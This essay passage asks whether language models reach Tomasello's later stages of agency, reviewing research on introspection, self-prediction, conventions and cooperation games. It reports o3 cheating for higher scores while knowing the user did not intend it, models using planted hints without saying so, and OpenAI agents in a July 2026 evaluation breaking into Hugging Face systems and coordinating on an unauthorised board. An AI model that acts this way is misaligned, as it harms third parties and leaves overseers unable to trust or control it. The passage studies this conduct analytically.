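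Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, added trials in which they left the network unaltered and told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some topic. The models that had passed the original test often called this an injection too, and couldn't tell the two apart even when given a separate option for it. Singh and colleagues conclude that a general sensitivity to anything unusual could explain the results. They compare this to a program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a number passes a threshold; such a program would be accurate without representing anything about itself.

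But copying human text doesn't explain the whole ability. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) tested a version of Gemma 3 that had been trained to predict text but not yet trained to be an assistant. It reported an injection about 40 per cent of the time, whether or not there was one. In another model, tested at successive stages of training, real detection first appeared after preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. If human descriptions of introspection were enough, the models should have been able to detect injections before that stage.

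The researchers also traced detection to features in the layers soon after the injection point, which respond to the disturbance and suppress later features that would otherwise produce the answer "no". This mechanism does monitor an internal state, but only narrowly. It does not evaluate whether a belief has good grounds, which Tomasello claims apes can do.

### Accurate or merely plausible?

A model can also describe itself correctly because most models behave alike. Similarly, someone who says "I get grumpy when I'm hungry" is probably right, but the same description would probably fit her neighbour. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) therefore proposes that introspection requires a model to judge its own state better than another model could with the same information.

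The evidence on whether language models can reflect on themselves is mixed. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Binder and colleagues in which a model trained to predict its own behaviour did so more accurately than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. But Song and colleagues found that models' judgements about grammar matched their own internal probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

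Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, ran the broadest test, with nine sets of behavioural measurements and models from six laboratories. One set measured, for each subject area, how often a model abandoned a correct answer when a user objected. Each model then predicted its own rates. When models saw only a description of the situation, the average correlation between prediction and behaviour was only 0.04. It rose to 0.24 when they saw the exact questions. But when the same models predicted how "capable AI agents in general" would behave, the correlation with their own behaviour was 0.28. Other models' predictions about themselves correlated even more strongly with a given model's behaviour, at 0.35.

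Models also described themselves as less prone to harmful behaviour than AI agents in general. Larger and newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, predicted AI behaviour somewhat better but showed no clear gain in knowledge specific to themselves.

These results are a good reason not to accept a model's account of its character as evidence that it reflects. They don't show that models can't monitor a decision while making it. Nobody asked the chimpanzees to forecast their own behaviour, and people are often wrong about why they act as they do. The reasoning a model writes out shouldn't be accepted as evidence of reflection either. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, when researchers planted hints in a prompt, models used them but mentioned them in only a minority of cases.

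### Four ways to have a rule

An agent can conform to a rule, represent it, correct others by it or treat itself as bound by it, and it can do some of these without the others. Tomasello's fourth stage requires that agents treat themselves as bound. A motorist may stop at a red light because the cars around her stop. She may also be able to explain the rule, and she may hoot at drivers who break it. None of this shows that she would stop at three in the morning when she is late and the road is empty.

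Language models can develop conventions without anyone giving them a rule. Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, repeatedly paired up models from a group. Each model in a pair picked a name from a list, and both earned points if the names matched. Each model's memory held only its own recent encounters, yet the whole group settled on a single name. Groups sometimes favoured one name even when individual models had no initial preference, and a minority that kept picking a different name could switch the group to it.

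This result shows how a convention can arise without a central organiser, but not that any model thought the others ought to follow it. Much simpler simulated agents also reach agreement in such games by repeating whatever has recently worked. Matching earned points, so the models also had no reason to break the convention. A better test would offer one model more points for using a different name, then check whether it kept to the convention and whether its partners objected if it didn't.

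Cooperation games are a closer test because players can gain by letting others down. Suppose four players can each put a coin into a pot, which the experimenter multiplies by 1.6 and shares equally. Each coin brings the group 1.6 but returns only 0.4 to the player who gave it. The group earns the most if everyone contributes, but each player earns more by keeping her own coin. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, David Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025) had language models play a game of this type in which they could choose to join a group whose members could pay to punish or reward one another. Some conventional models kept cooperation high, while models trained to reason at length, such as OpenAI's o1 series, often sustained less of it.

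Paying to punish a free rider is a way of correcting others, but a model may do it to increase its later earnings. Models' training data also includes descriptions of experiments like this one. Still, the poor results from reasoning models show that getting better at deciding what to do doesn't by itself make a model more cooperative.

### When the rule gets in the way

To find out whether a system treats a rule as binding, we need cases where the rule conflicts with its task. METR described some in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). OpenAI's o3 model sometimes cheated to get a higher score on programming tasks. When METR asked it whether the user had intended this kind of behaviour, it answered no ten times out of ten. It could represent the standard but did not always act on it. Similarly, the young children said they should share stickers equally and then kept more for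 themselves.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation went outside its intended limits and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI described the incident in *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). METR's report that month, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the evaluation was scored. Their goal was still connected with their assigned task, but they had gone far beyond what anyone had authorised.

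According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, OpenAI shelved the planned public release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September, after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. This suggests the July incident wasn't peculiar to one evaluation. The model may still have stayed within its limits often, as people usually keep to rules that they sometimes break.

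One violation doesn't prove that an agent lacks norms. A person who breaks a promise may still think she was bound by it, and may show this by admitting the breach or making amends. An apology from a language model is poor evidence that it holds itself to a norm, because the model can write one without giving anything up. It would be stronger evidence if an agent reported its own breach without being asked, when doing so lowered its score. METR found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents joined the July attack, but we can't credit the other 500 with restraint unless we know that they had the opportunity to join and declined.

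These events are evidence that current agents don't reliably keep to the limits people set, but they are weaker evidence about why. An agent might fail to recognise a limit, recognise it but give it too little weight, or treat it as one more obstacle. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by giving agents a task they can't finish within the rules, after checking that they know what the rules forbid. An agent that stopped, even when nobody seemed to be watching and it would lose the reward, would behave much more like the three-year-olds who turned down a bribe to abandon a partner.

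### Were the agents acting together?

The evaluators had meant to keep the agents in the July incident apart, but METR reported that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, nearly 60 per agent, on an unauthorised board. This is much more explicit communication than chimpanzees showed when they had to leave their raisins and work together to get bananas.

The agents could still have been pursuing the same task in parallel. Agents with the same assignment would each benefit from reading what the others had found. Those built on the same or similar models may also react to a message in much the same way, which makes it easy to coordinate without any agreement. Counting messages can't establish joint agency in Tomasello's sense. Signs of it would include agents taking on unequal roles for the group's benefit, complaining when one of them gave up, or continuing to help after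 finishing their own part.

I think "coordinated action" is the safest description. Even clear evidence of joint agency wouldn't show that the agents behave well, because partners can hold one another to a standard that outsiders reject, as a gang of burglars does when it punishes informers.

### Agency as a status

Drawing on sociology and anthropology, Timaite and Castelle argue in *Agents without Agency* that agency is a status people give one another in social life, and they reject the search for it inside a model. This status involves both flexibility and accountability. Flexibility means controlling one's behaviour, designing it for a purpose and anticipating how others will react. Accountability means being open to praise or blame and having duties and a right to act. Timaite and Castelle ask whether we would blame an AI agent for a failure, expect it to answer for what it did, or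 give it a gift and expect one in return. They think these questions still sound absurd for current models, partly because blaming a model that doesn't keep learning changes nothing.

This view fits Tomasello's fourth stage better than his others. He too thinks an obligation exists between people who can make demands on each other, so examining a single brain or network could never reveal all of it. The view fits the other stages less well because, for example, a lizard goes round a transparent barrier whether or not anyone regards it as an agent. Status also can't replace self-control. Timaite and Castelle note that California has licensed a driverless car. The state could later withdraw the licence, but neither decision would change how the car drives.

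Their practical warning is persuasive. A company that presents its product as an agent may find it easier to shift blame onto the product. After an incident like the one in July, people can investigate what happened inside the agents without holding the agents accountable for it.

### A different order, or an imitation?

AI systems may be acquiring Tomasello's capacities in a different order from the one in which they evolved. They could state moral rules before they could act in the world, and many can correct other people's errors better than their own. This would fit Chai and Railton's approach, which lists self-reflection, joint planning and self-regulation by norms as further capacities of sophisticated agents, without making each depend on the one before. It would also mean that engineers need not follow the evolutionary order Tomasello recommends.

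The other reading is that the later stages are mostly imitation. On this view, models have learned to talk like reflective and principled people, but their behavior depends on what training rewarded. Their generic, flattering self-descriptions fit this view well, as does the case of the model that cheated even though it knew what the user wanted. Verschure thinks agents that govern themselves by norms must infer norms nobody has told them, answer to them and help to create new ones, a standard that would be hard to meet by imitation.

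The evidence supports different conclusions about the two stages. Models do monitor themselves to some extent, and preference training can produce this ability, while training on human text alone apparently doesn't. Models can also clearly represent norms and sometimes enforce them, but nobody has shown that they treat norms as binding on themselves. To test more directly whether they are only imitating people, researchers could train a model on text without moral talk and then let copies of it work together for a long time. If the copies began to object to cheating, and accepted such objections when they themselves had cheated, they could not have copied this behaviour from people.
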